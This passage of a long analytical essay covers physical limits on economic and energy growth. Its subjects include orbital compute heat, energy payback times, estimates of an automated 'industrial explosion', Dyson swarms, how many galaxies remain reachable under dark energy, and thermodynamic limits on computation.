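*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the back of the solar array so that no separate radiator is needed. All the sunlight the array absorbs becomes heat in the same sheet, whether or not it powers a chip first. A black sheet facing the Sun at the Earth's distance and radiating from both sides settles at about 331 K (58 °C), well below the temperature Musk gives for the chips.

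Zhu and Zhu describe orbit as a thermal quarantine for computing, but warn that each launch releases heat on Earth, which the satellites must offset. That seems manageable. If a rocket burns 1,000 tonnes of methane, releasing about 5 × 10¹³ joules, and carries ten satellites that run at 250 kilowatts each, the satellites will have kept that much heat away from the ground after eight months. This estimate leaves out the energy used to build the rocket and the satellites.

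Satellites in low orbit would also send some of their waste heat to the Earth. The Earth fills a quarter of the sky from 1,000 kilometres up and nearly a third from 500 kilometres, so a satellite that radiates evenly in all directions sends that share of its heat to the planet. This is about as much heat as black solar panels on the ground would add for the same collected power. The effect is negligible at the scale of present plans, but moving an economy into space to avoid the heat limit would require higher orbits or radiators that face away from the Earth.

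Once most energy use is far enough from Earth, the next limit is the Sun's full output. Growing from the heat limit to that level would take about 1,000 more years at two per cent a year, or 140 years at fifteen per cent. After that, the speed of light would limit growth.

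## How fast an automated economy could add energy supply

The time to reach any ceiling depends mostly on the growth rate, and the forecasts above took that rate from past trends. An economy in which machines did all the work might grow much faster. It would still need energy to build its power supply, which limits how fast it can grow.

### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a solar panel, or of any other energy system, is the time it needs to produce as much energy as building it took. Suppose that a square metre of panel takes 1,260 megajoules to make and install, and delivers 40 watts averaged over day and night. It repays that energy in

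1.26 × 10⁹ / 40 = 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds,

or one year, which is about right for large solar farms today. If an economy ran entirely on such panels and spent all their output on making more, each panel would supply the energy for one new panel a year. The new panels would do the same, so capacity would grow at a continuous rate of 1 a year and double every ln 2 = 0.69 years, or about eight months. For a payback time T, the growth rate r obeys

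r ≤ 1/T,

and the doubling time is at least T ln 2. An economy that spends only half its energy on new supply can grow at most half as fast. It can beat the bound for a while by burning a stock of fuel to make panels, but not once panels supply most of its energy.

Labour and equipment costs limit solar power today more than the energy needed to make panels does. They make up most of a panel's price, so a panel takes several times as long to earn back its price as to generate the energy used to make it. This energy payback time would matter much more if robots did the labour and also built the equipment.

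### Growth with present methods

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast production could grow if AI could do all the work people do, including physical work through robots. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, worked out the details in a four-part series of posts the same year.

He starts from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The 2017 tables cover about 400 industries, and companion tables list the buildings and machines each one holds. Binder replaces the workers with robots and computers, then looks for the fastest growth the economy could sustain if it reinvested everything it made. In such an economy

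x = Ax + Dx + rKx.

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry, Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and Kx is all the equipment they hold. Only one mix of industries lets them all grow at the same rate r, and that rate is the maximum. In an economy with a single industry, if each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials, wears out 10 cents' worth of equipment, and requires a stock of 60 cents' worth of equipment, the remaining 50 cents can expand that stock at a rate of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 per year, which doubles the economy in ten months.

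Binder finds that an automated economy using current American production methods could double its physical output roughly every year. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks, and even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth much.

The growth rate rises to about 1.15 a year, a doubling every seven months, if factories run at an emergency pace and do without the offices and services that only human workers need. Switching that economy to electricity from today's solar panels lowers the rate to 0.48, a doubling every 17 months. The power supply is then the main constraint. Counting inputs all along the supply chain, solar electricity has a payback time of 1.57 years, which by itself caps growth at 0.64 a year. No other industry's payback time is nearly as long. With fossil fuels, energy that cost nothing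 would raise the maximum rate only from 1.15 to 1.5, because the economy would still have to make steel and machine tools.

These rates leave out construction delays and describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which the United States does not have. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models how a planner could reach that mix from today's economy, which makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machines for rapid growth. In the model, the planner does best by building up machinery, metals and construction first, whatever it ultimately wants more of.

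Energy supply is slow to expand because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment. Even with factories running day and night, no construction delays and living standards held constant, energy output would take 2.4 years to double. Realistic delays raise that to about four years, and the next doubling would take about two more. If the economy saves only 30 per cent of its output and construction delays average a year, the first doubling would take nearly seven years.

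### Why delays cost more when growth is fast

Today's factories are designed for expensive labour and cheap borrowing. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates how much faster the economy could grow if builders chose among existing and older methods to suit cheap robot labour. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne, so it might now be the better design. Durability would also be worth much less. If the economy doubles every year, it will be a billion times larger by the time a thirty-year machine wears out, so the machine's last decades of work will hardly matter. With such changes, the paper's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, which means the economy doubles every four to eight months.

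Delays keep the rate from rising much further. Suppose that capital produces new capital at a rate a, but each new machine starts work only after a delay τ. The growth rate then satisfies

r = a e^(−rτ).

With a = 1 per year, a three-month delay reduces the growth rate r by 18 per cent, to 0.82 per year. With a = 10 per year, the same delay reduces r by 62 per cent, to 3.8 per year. With this delay, making the machines ten times as productive therefore increases the growth rate less than fivefold.

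### The thermodynamic floor on making materials

Better technology can shorten the energy payback time by using less material per watt of capacity or less energy to produce each kilogram of material. The second law of thermodynamics limits the energy saved per kilogram, because turning an ore into a metal takes at least the difference in free energy between the two.

Splitting one mole of aluminium oxide into metal and oxygen takes at least 1,582 kilojoules and yields 54 grams of aluminium, so the minimum energy needed is 29 megajoules per kilogram of metal. Typical production uses about 76 megajoules per kilogram, counting the fuel burned to generate the electricity. The best aluminium and iron plants use at most about twice the minimum for each metal, and decades of engineering have barely narrowed the gap.

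The theoretical minimum energy needed to produce some materials is below zero. Copper, for example, usually comes from sulphide ores, and turning their sulphur into sulphuric acid releases more energy than freeing the copper takes. Producers still use about 37 megajoules per kilogram of copper, largely because they have to dig up and crush some 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. The chemical minimum is therefore a poor guide to how much energy a copper producer could save.

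### A solar grid that could double in weeks

The last part of Binder's series describes a solar grid designed to repay the energy used to build it as quickly as possible. Each component needs to last only one year. The panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over soil, and weighs 100 grams per square metre. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly, and each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Making a square metre of panel takes 4.1 megajoules, about half of it for the plastic. That square metre produces 40 watts, so it repays the energy in 28 hours.

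Building the equipment to deliver the power takes far more energy than making the panels. With a 1,000-kilometre transmission line and iron-air batteries for the night, the system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it. Cables, towers and converters account for nearly two-thirds of that energy. If every material were made using the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the system would take 3.4 days.

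A payback time of 10.4 days would allow a doubling every 7.2 days if factories took no energy to build and worked instantly. But an aluminium smelting cell in Binder's design takes 2.6 terajoules (a terajoule is 10¹² joules) to build. Making the metal it produces in a year takes 62 terajoules, so building the cell uses as much energy as making about 16 days' worth of metal. Spread over a thirty-year life, this would add almost nothing to the energy needed per kilogram. In an economy that doubles every 13 days, however, the average cell is 19 days old, and building cells adds more than four-fifths to the energy needed per kilogram.

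The payback time therefore rises with the growth rate:

T = T₀ + Cr.

T₀ is the payback time if building the factories took no energy, 10.4 days, and C is 154 days² for this grid. Setting r = 1/T gives a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Including the days materials spend in processing and the two to three weeks most factories take to build raises the doubling time to 16 days.

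| Design | Payback time (days) | Doubling time from payback alone (days) | Doubling time with factories and delays (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 | 1.2 | 9.2 |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 km line, no storage | 12.3 | 8.5 | 23 |
| 1,000 km line, with storage | 10.4 | 7.2 | 16 |

The first design recovers the energy used to build it about six times as fast as the last, but doubles less than twice as fast. Even if every step in the supply chain also waited twelve days for transport, the doubling times would range from about ten days to a month.

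Parts of the design are speculative. Nobody yet makes these two-layer perovskite panels on a large scale, and a catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to help design the grid and estimate the size of its factories. But the doubling time would still be short if his estimates were far off. If every part took three times as much energy as he estimates, the doubling time, excluding delays, would rise from 13 days to 29. With factories that need as much equipment as today's, he gets 32 days.

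### Scarce elements

If energy supply doubled every 16 days, it would grow from today's 20 terawatts to 6,000 in just over four months. Binder's panels could deliver roughly that much if they covered all the world's land. Waste heat would become a planetary problem on the way, and several elements would run short.

Whether an element runs short depends on how much of it counts as available. Reserves are deposits that would be profitable to mine at current prices with current methods. Resources also include deposits that might become worth mining later. The table divides reserves by the amounts Binder's design needs.

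| Element | Main use in the design | Needed for 100 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Supply that would use up reserves (TW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | Perovskite | 0.31 | At most 0.19 | 60 |
| Iodine | Perovskite | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 |
| Tin | Thin layers in the panel | 1.2 | 6.0 | 480 |
| Nickel | Batteries | 26 | 140 | 540 |
| Copper | Cables and converters | 88 | 980 | 1,100 |
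| Iron | Towers and batteries | 2,750 | 87,000 | 3,200 |

Running out of reserves need not stop growth. Iodine resources exceed 90 billion tonnes if seawater is included, though extraction would cost more. Alternative sources of caesium are harder to find, but only the perovskite needs it, and other panel designs should work without it.

Binder expects copper to become a limit only once panels cover most of the land. This assumes miners can eventually find and extract the 5,000 to 6,000 million tonnes that one estimate puts in the ground, including undiscovered deposits. Known reserves would run out before panels covered a fifth of the land. Poorer ores also take more energy to extract copper from. Below about 0.1 per cent copper, the metal is probably trapped in ordinary rock, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Builders would switch to aluminium well before they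 had to mine such rock. An aluminium cable is thicker than a copper cable that carries the same current, but it weighs half as much, and aluminium is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust.

These panels last a year, so once growth stopped, the economy would have to rebuild the entire grid every year, which would take only about three per cent of its energy. Using scarce elements in panels does not destroy them, but the economy would have to recycle nearly all of them, because mining a fresh supply each year would soon exhaust even large resources.

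Binder expects that if an economy kept burning fossil fuels, oil would be the only resource to run truly short, after the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last longer, but their effect on the climate would limit their use before they ran out.

### An earlier estimate from robots and animals

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar reach similar speeds by a different route. They describe three stages:

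1. AI directs human workers. Better workers, better-run firms and people moving from office jobs into manual work could together raise physical output about tenfold.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots. Their number at first doubles in about a year.
3. Very small machines build things almost atom by atom, and the doubling time falls to days or weeks.

They base the second-stage figure partly on American manufacturing, which each year produces about half the value of its physical capital. That suggests a doubling every two years, and they expect better management by AI to shorten it to a year or less. This is a simpler version of Binder's method, so it isn't surprising that the results agree.

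The third stage rests on weaker evidence. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think machines might double as quickly. They also extrapolate from industries whose costs fall as production grows. On their middle assumption, the doubling time would shrink a thousandfold, to about nine hours, before robots reached the number the Earth's sunlight can support. On their most aggressive assumption, it would drop below a second.

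Energy payback rules out the second of those figures and makes the first doubtful. Even the grid in Binder's series that takes the least energy to build would need just over seven hours to double, assuming that every material is made with the thermodynamic minimum of energy and that the factories need none. Robots can multiply faster than their power supply only until they use up the spare power. Like Forethought's estimate of effective compute, those figures come from a rough research note.

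### Chips, tasks and demand

Chip production might be slower to expand than power supply. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory, estimates that even with AI doing all office work at ten times human speed and humanoid robots in the factories, chip production would grow by only 8.4 to 9.1 per cent a year instead of 7. The engineer calls the growth figure a guess and applies it only to the next two or three years. A leading-edge factory takes two to four years to build, and a single batch of wafers can take months. Engineers have to run real batches to find out why chips fail, because thousands of process steps interact in ways that nobody can fully simulate.

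Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long delays by starting more factories early. That works if the economy doubles every year, because a factory that takes two years to build then only has to be large enough for an economy four times the size of the one that started it. If the economy doubled every 16 days, it would grow about fifty-trillion-fold in those two years, and no amount of planning ahead would be enough. Doubling in weeks therefore requires either chip factories that take weeks to build or an economy that needs hardly any new chips as it grows.

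The economists Jones and Tonetti expect tasks that still depend on people to hold growth back. In their model, automation speeds up growth, but output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and 19 per cent higher by 2060, than it would otherwise have been. Binder answers that if one task in twenty still needed people, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This assumes the freed workers can learn the remaining task, which is more plausible for cleaning than for repairing chip machinery. The larger disagreement is about how much AI will automate, and input-output tables cannot settle it.

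Demand might run out as well. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is three or four doublings, far fewer than the thirteen it would take for energy use to equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Further growth would need people or machines with much larger ambitions, such as winning an arms race or building in space. Binder expects regulation to slow the expansion but doubts that regulation would stop it everywhere, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

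All these growth rates are maximums. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. That criticism seems fair for the doubling times of weeks, which assume robots nobody has built and owners who want growth above almost everything else.

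Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for more studies in which researchers choose a specific technology, state their assumptions about the available AI systems, and estimate the time or resources needed to develop the technology. The only public example it identifies is Binder's work on energy. It argues that biological comparisons, such as the one with fruit flies, are weak evidence on their own. A study of chip factories would be especially useful because they may determine whether an economy could use a fast-growing power supply.

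## How much energy the reachable universe holds

An automated economy that doubled every eight months would outgrow the sunlight reaching the Earth in about nine years, and would then need the rest of the Sun's output. Premise 1 is that any agent can reach only a finite amount of free energy. Since the Sun and every other star are stocks of fuel, whether this is true depends on how much matter an agent can reach and how much of that matter it can turn into free energy.

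### The Sun's energy budget

The Sun shines at 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Over a life of ten billion years, or 3.16 × 10¹⁷ seconds, it gives off

3.8 × 10²⁶ × 3.16 × 10¹⁷ = 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules,

and a little under half of that has already gone. The Sun's mass of 2.0 × 10³⁰ kilograms is equivalent, by E = mc², to 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules. Its light therefore carries away only about 0.07 per cent of its mass-energy. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, give the same share for a typical star. It is small because turning hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass, and a star like the Sun fuses roughly a tenth of its hydrogen before it swells up and dies.

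A Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around a star, would catch sunlight that now escapes, without increasing the Sun's output. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe how machines could build a swarm out of the planet Mercury. Half of Mercury's mass would make an iron shell around the Sun half a millimetre thick, and the mirrors could be much thinner. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to dig up rock, launch it and turn it into mirrors, which beam more power back. If each batch takes five years to process, the machines finish dismantling Mercury after 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four.

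On these figures, a mirror collects enough energy in under three days to launch the material for another one, so the processing time limits how fast mirrors can be built. The plan needs no new physics, but it does need mining, smelting and launching equipment that can copy itself without human help, which nobody has built.

Removing gas from the Sun, known as star lifting, would make more of its hydrogen usable. Fusing all the hydrogen would release about 9 × 10⁴⁴ joules, seven or eight times what the Sun will radiate. Pulling the whole Sun apart against its own gravity would take about 6 × 10⁴¹ joules, which is less than a thousandth of what the fusion would release but equals all of the Sun's light for some 50 million years. The engineering is far more speculative than a Dyson swarm. Someone would have to drive gas off the surface, store it and fuse it, and ordinary hydrogen fuses so slowly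 that a cubic metre of the Sun's core produces only a few hundred watts. Reactors under development use rarer forms of hydrogen instead. An agent could also divide the Sun into several small stars, which would fuse most of their hydrogen on their own.

Black holes could release much more. Matter falling towards one circles it in a disc and heats up until it shines. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the energy released this way at 5.7 per cent of the matter's mass. For a mass like the Sun's, that is 10⁴⁶ joules, more than 80 times what the Sun will radiate over its lifetime. Astronomers can see such discs, so the physics is well supported, but the nearest known black hole is about 1,600 light-years away and nobody knows how to add matter to one at a controlled rate. In theory, a very small artificial black hole would evaporate and turn nearly all its mass into radiation. This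 is the most speculative method, because nobody has observed a black hole evaporating or knows how to make one.

### Why expansion at light speed ends exponential growth

An agent that wants more energy than the Sun supplies has to reach other stars. If it spreads in every direction at speed v, it fills a sphere of radius X = vt after t years, and if stars are evenly spread, its energy supply grows as t³. Nachtrieb and Smith's model gives a growth rate of 3v/X for such a sphere, which equals 3/t, or 3 per cent a year after 100 years, 0.3 per cent after 1,000 and 0.0003 per cent after a million. This rate doesn't depend on speed, so an agent expanding at half the speed of light has the same percentage growth at any date as one expanding at light speed, though it fills only an eighth of the volume.

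The volume of a sphere expanding at constant speed grows by a factor of 10²⁴ between its hundredth year and its ten-billionth. Exponential growth at three per cent a year would reach the same factor in about 1,840 years. Because the sphere's volume grows as the cube of time, each doubling takes 26 per cent of the time that has already passed, so an agent that has been expanding for a million years needs another 260,000 to double the volume it occupies.

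The actual distribution of stars makes growth slower than this. The Milky Way is a disc, so once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, the number of stars inside it grows roughly as t² and the growth rate falls to 2/t. After filling the galaxy, the agent crosses mostly empty space for up to millions of years before reaching another large galaxy.

### The cosmic event horizon

Over billions of years, the expansion of space also matters. The distances between far-apart galaxies are growing, and the growth is speeding up. Cosmologists describe this with a scale factor a(t), which is 1 today and will be 2 when those distances have doubled. Light always covers one light-year a year. But when a is 2, a light-year of travel is worth only half a light-year on a map of the galaxies as they are now. The farthest point on that map that light leaving today can ever reach is

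R = ∫ c dt / a(t), from today to the infinite future.

The standard explanation for the acceleration is dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space evenly. If its density stays constant, a(t) will eventually double about every 12 billion years. Light then covers half as much distance on the map in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before, so the total is finite, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …. Ord calculates that R is 16.5 billion light-years, and *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives 16.6 billion. Nothing sent from Earth today can ever reach a galaxy beyond this boundary, which is called the cosmic event horizon.

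Telescopes can see galaxies that are now out of reach, because the light arriving today set out when they were closer to us. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light-years, and less than five per cent of its galaxies are still within reach. Astronomers can identify them by redshift, the fraction by which the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light. Ord puts the limit at a redshift of 1.8. An older calculation in *A Map of the Universe* put it at 1.69.

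Gravity holds some groups of galaxies together despite the expansion of the universe. The Milky Way belongs to one such group, the Local Group, which has about 55 members. According to Ord, every galaxy outside the group will be out of reach in about 150 billion years.

### Reachable galaxies and the cost of delay

Ord estimates that 20 billion galaxies lie inside the horizon. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures are much lower, as the table shows. The constant-speed columns scale Ord's distance in proportion to the speed and his number of galaxies in proportion to the speed cubed.

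| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Distance if the probe coasts (billion light-years) | Galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg | Distance at constant speed (billion light-years) | Galaxies, from Ord's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million | 8.2 | 2.5 billion |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | 13.2 | 10 billion |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 16.3 | 19 billion |

Much of the gap comes from how the probes travel. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that probes coast all the way, so the expansion of space gradually slows them relative to the galaxies they pass. Ord assumes that probes stop along the way and accelerate again. Armstrong and Sandberg also count only bright galaxies, which are less than half as common as the ones Ord counts.

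An agent that delays its expansion loses only a small fraction of the reachable universe unless the delay is very long. Each year the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion, or three galaxies. By Ord's estimates, waiting a million years would lose about one galaxy in 5,000, and waiting a hundred million years would lose one in 50. The loss rises to a fifth after a billion years and four-fifths after ten billion.

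Ord concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the spacecraft faster, or the project more likely to succeed, by one part in five billion. For speed, one part in 15 billion would be enough, because the number of reachable galaxies grows as the cube of the speed. This assumes that nobody else takes the galaxies in the meantime.

### A launch powered by six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilization with a Dyson swarm could reach billions of galaxies using very little of its energy. Each probe carries a machine that can copy itself from local materials. They assume this machine weighs 30 grams, since an acorn of about one gram can already build a tree that makes more acorns. Fixed launchers near the Sun accelerate the probes, so the probes carry fuel only for slowing down. With fusion rockets, a probe launched at 80 per cent of light speed weighs 15 tonnes.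 Sending two to each of the 762 million galaxies takes 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. If the swarm converts a third of the Sun's light and the launchers waste half of that, this is six hours of sunlight. With a self-copying machine of 500 tonnes, their upper limit, the launch would take 11,400 years of sunlight.

The weakest part of the plan is probably its treatment of dust between galaxies. At these speeds, a grain one or two hundredths of a millimetre across hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that each probe can fold itself into a cross-section of one square centimetre, but a 15-tonne probe that narrow would be about 150 kilometres long at the density of water. The number of copies needed grows exponentially with the cross-section. At 100 square centimetres, by the same formula, it would take tens of trillions of copies to get one to the farthest galaxies, unless the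 probes carry shields or can survive harder impacts. Armstrong and Sandberg mention shields but leave them out of the calculation. Their low energy estimate therefore depends on very light probes or good shielding, though even thousands of times more energy would be small compared with what one galaxy contains.

### What the reachable stars contain

Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the stars and stellar remnants reachable at 99 per cent of light speed have a total mass of 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ kilograms. The next table shows what each way of using a star would yield from the Sun and from all of these stars and remnants together.

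| Method | Share of mass released | From the Sun (joules) | From all stars in reach (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting the light | 0.07% | 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁶⁴ |
| Fusing all the hydrogen | About 0.5% | 9 × 10⁴⁴ | 8 × 10⁶⁴ |
| Feeding black holes | 5.7% | 1.0 × 10⁴⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁶⁶ |
| Complete conversion | 100% | 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁶⁷ |

Converting all the matter in reach into energy would yield 2 × 10⁶⁹ joules. Stars make up less than one per cent of that matter. Nearly all the rest is dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas so thin that it may be impossible to collect.

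The possible energy supply ranges over a factor of more than 100,000, depending on technology. This range makes little difference to an economy that grows at a constant rate. If energy use could keep growing by three per cent a year, it would exhaust all the starlight in about 3,200 years, and converting all the matter completely to energy would add only 400 years. The speed of light rules out such growth much earlier. The size of the supply matters far more to an agent that grows slowly or not at all, because it determines how much that agent can do in total.

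### If dark energy is changing

These figures assume that dark energy has a constant density. Physicists describe its behaviour with a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density, and constant dark energy has w = −1. The results of other values are quite different:

- Between −1 and −1/3, expansion still accelerates and the number of reachable galaxies is still finite.
- Above −1/3, expansion no longer accelerates, the horizon disappears, and an agent could eventually reach any galaxy.
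- If w stays below −1, expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and an agent has only a limited time to use anything.

In March 2025, researchers with the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps the positions of galaxies, reported signs that w has changed. *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025) combines the map with the oldest light in the universe and finds a deviation from constant dark energy of about three standard deviations. If dark energy were constant, a deviation this large would occur by chance about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually require five standard deviations to call something a discovery. The result also assumes that w changes linearly as the universe expands.

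The fits favour dark energy that has recently been weakening. If it weakened far enough, the horizon would disappear. But the measurements cover only the past, and the straight line fitted to them may not describe the next hundred billion years. Ord also doubts that losing the horizon would make energy unlimited. Most matter may decay before anyone arrives to use it, and an agent that could expand for ever would eventually run into others doing the same.

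### Dyson's scheme for endless thought

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way for a living being to think forever on a fixed stock of energy. In his scheme, the speed of thought and the energy per thought are both proportional to the being's temperature T, so its power use is proportional to T². Suppose the being halves its temperature at each stage of its life and makes each stage twice as long as the last. It thinks half as fast for twice as long, so every stage contains the same number of thoughts. Each thought uses half as much energy as in the stage before, so each stage uses half as much energy as the last, and the being can go on thinking without using up its stock.

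Very cold bodies shed heat too slowly even for this reduced power, so Dyson's being has to hibernate between periods of thought, and for longer as it cools. It also needs memory that grows without limit, or it will eventually repeat itself, and surroundings that keep getting colder. A universe whose expansion accelerates for ever provides neither. No structure that stays in contact with itself can grow wider than the horizon, so the being's memory is limited. The horizon also gives off very faint radiation, as a black hole does, with a temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin if dark energy is constant. Space never gets colder than that, so the energy needed to erase a bit stops falling.

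Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, use these facts to calculate the most that any civilization could compute. They imagine machines that spread out from one place at almost the speed of light, copy themselves, turn all the matter they find into radiation, and beam it back. A beam can get home only from within half the horizon distance, which leaves an eighth of the volume, and expansion weakens the beams on the way. They conclude that a 64th of the energy in the horizon's matter would arrive, or 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. Dividing this by the Landauer limit at the lowest possible temperature gives

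3.5 × 10⁶⁷ / (2.6 × 10⁻⁵³) = 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits.

Krauss and Starkman seem to correct twice for the thinning of matter as space expands. By their own formula for a single beam, the average beam keeps 36 per cent of its energy, so the bound should be about three times higher. They say it does not help to let the machines compute where they are and send home only the answers, which gives about a sixth as many bits because the machines lose contact with the centre too soon.

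The bound also follows only if dark energy is constant, the expansion starts now, and the results must end up in one place. It applies to bits that the civilization erases, so it doesn't limit reversible steps. Those steps still don't allow endless thought, because the finite region inside the horizon can hold only a finite memory, and correcting errors takes energy even at the lowest temperature. Krauss and Starkman add that computing power cannot keep doubling every 18 months for more than 600 years. That figure covers the roughly 400 doublings from a single bit to 10¹²⁰, so the time would be shorter starting from today's computing power.

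### Waiting for a colder universe

If erasing a bit takes less energy when the surroundings are colder, an agent might benefit from saving its energy for later. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković used this idea in 2017 to explain why astronomers see no signs of alien civilizations. The temperature of the cosmic background radiation is now 2.7 kelvin and falls as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach the minimum set by the cosmic horizon, where a joule can erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. By this estimate, the mass-energy of the Earth alone could eventually power more erasures than that of the whole observable universe could now. Old civilizations may therefore be aestivating, which means sleeping through a hot season. They lose little by letting the stars burn while they wait, since a star loses less than a thousandth of its mass as starlight.

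The factor of 10³⁰ is an upper limit that an agent could hardly approach. At the lowest temperature, a computer the size of a galaxy supercluster would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Sandberg and colleagues also consider an agent that has to finish within 10³³ years, in case protons decay. It has to use its energy faster, and its own waste heat keeps it at 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ kelvin. The gain from waiting is then about 400,000. (They put this agent's total at 10⁸⁰ erasures, but the power and temperature they give imply about 10⁹⁰.)

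Bennett and colleagues object that the argument does not distinguish energy from free energy. It assumes that an agent must dump the entropy from its computing into the background radiation. But the universe is full of systems that have not yet reached their maximum entropy, such as hot stars near cold gas, and an agent can move the entropy into those instead. For each bit of entropy these systems can still absorb, the agent can erase one bit of memory, whatever the temperature of space.

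Two tanks of water show how this works. One is at 400 K and the other at 200 K (ignoring the fact that real water would boil or freeze), and each takes one joule to warm by one kelvin. A perfect heat engine runs between them and powers a machine that erases bits by pushing their entropy into the colder tank. The energy stays in the tanks, so both end at 300 K. Their entropy has risen by

ln(300² / (400 × 200)) = 0.118 joules per kelvin,

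enough to erase 1.2 × 10²² bits. The temperature of space does not appear in the calculation. The agent would get the same number now or in a trillion years, so it gains nothing by waiting.

Once the tanks are at the same temperature, waiting does help. The only difference left to exploit is the one between the tanks and space. If a store of heat capacity C has temperature T_R and space has temperature T, the agent can erase

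N = (C / k ln 2)(x − 1 − ln x) bits, where x = T_R/T.

With a store at 300 K and space at 3 K, the expression in the second bracket equals 94. If the agent waits until space has cooled to 0.003 K, the value rises to almost 100,000, about a thousand times as large. An agent that erases bits at 3 K and then lets its store cool along with space gets almost nothing more, because the gain from each small drop in temperature is proportional to the square of the drop.

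Bennett and colleagues argue that an intelligence need not wait for space to cool while it can still find unused matter. It can build a sealed box around some of the background radiation and put its entropy there, which keeps the entropy under control and the process reversible. Waiting helps only after the intelligence has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it to one temperature. Until then, the cooling of space gives it another reason to expand, since even inert matter is useful for making boxes.

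The reply removes the reason to stay idle now, and with it the proposed explanation for why we see no signs of other civilizations. It does not refute the claim that a joule can erase far more bits in a cold universe, and an agent that carelessly radiates heat into space today gives up part of that later gain. The reply also assumes nearly perfect engines and insulation. An agent whose machines leaked heat would have more reason to wait. Bennett and colleagues leave open whether even the remaining advantage would survive in a more realistic model of the far future.

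### How firm premise 1 is

Premise 1 is very secure up to any fixed date. Nothing travels faster than light, so an agent that starts today can reach only a finite region by then, containing a finite amount of matter. Whether the premise holds for all future time depends on dark energy. If expansion keeps accelerating, the reachable matter will always be finite. If it does not, we cannot tell from the evidence whether the supply has a limit.

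Dark energy might also be an exception. Its density stays the same as space expands, so the total keeps growing. Ord notes that an agent able to extract it would have a supply with no upper limit. No known process could extract it. Free energy comes from differences, such as the difference in temperature between a hot tank and a cold one, and constant dark energy is the same everywhere. Sandberg and colleagues judge it unusable in principle.

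Neither exception matters for an agent that never leaves the solar system. The Sun holds nearly all of the solar system's mass and can supply at most 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules. It will supply less than a thousandth of that unless someone finds a better way to use a star than collecting its light.

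## Whether capability and value can grow when energy does not

A finite supply of energy limits how many physical operations an agent can carry out, at least when those operations erase information. It limits how intelligent the agent can become, or how much value it can create, only if more intelligence or value always takes more operations. None of the four premises includes that assumption.

An agent with a fixed energy supply can still do more by using less energy per operation or fewer operations per task. A program that sorts a thousand items by comparing every pair makes 499,500 comparisons, while a better program needs about 9,000. Any program that sorts by comparing items needs at least 8,530 in the worst case, because the items could be in any of 1000! orders and each comparison at best halves the possibilities. Better software can therefore reduce the number of comparisons by a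 factor of about 55, but almost no further. Chips face a similar limit, the Landauer limit, on the energy needed to erase a bit, though they still use far more than that minimum.

Perrier assumes that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations. Even under this assumption, a limit on energy would not by itself limit intelligence, because his equations include a factor for how much intelligence each operation yields, and he gives no maximum for it.

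### What more compute buys

Developers usually measure a language model's error by how badly it predicts the next word of text it has not seen. As they use more compute (computation) for training, the error tends to fall along a curve of the form

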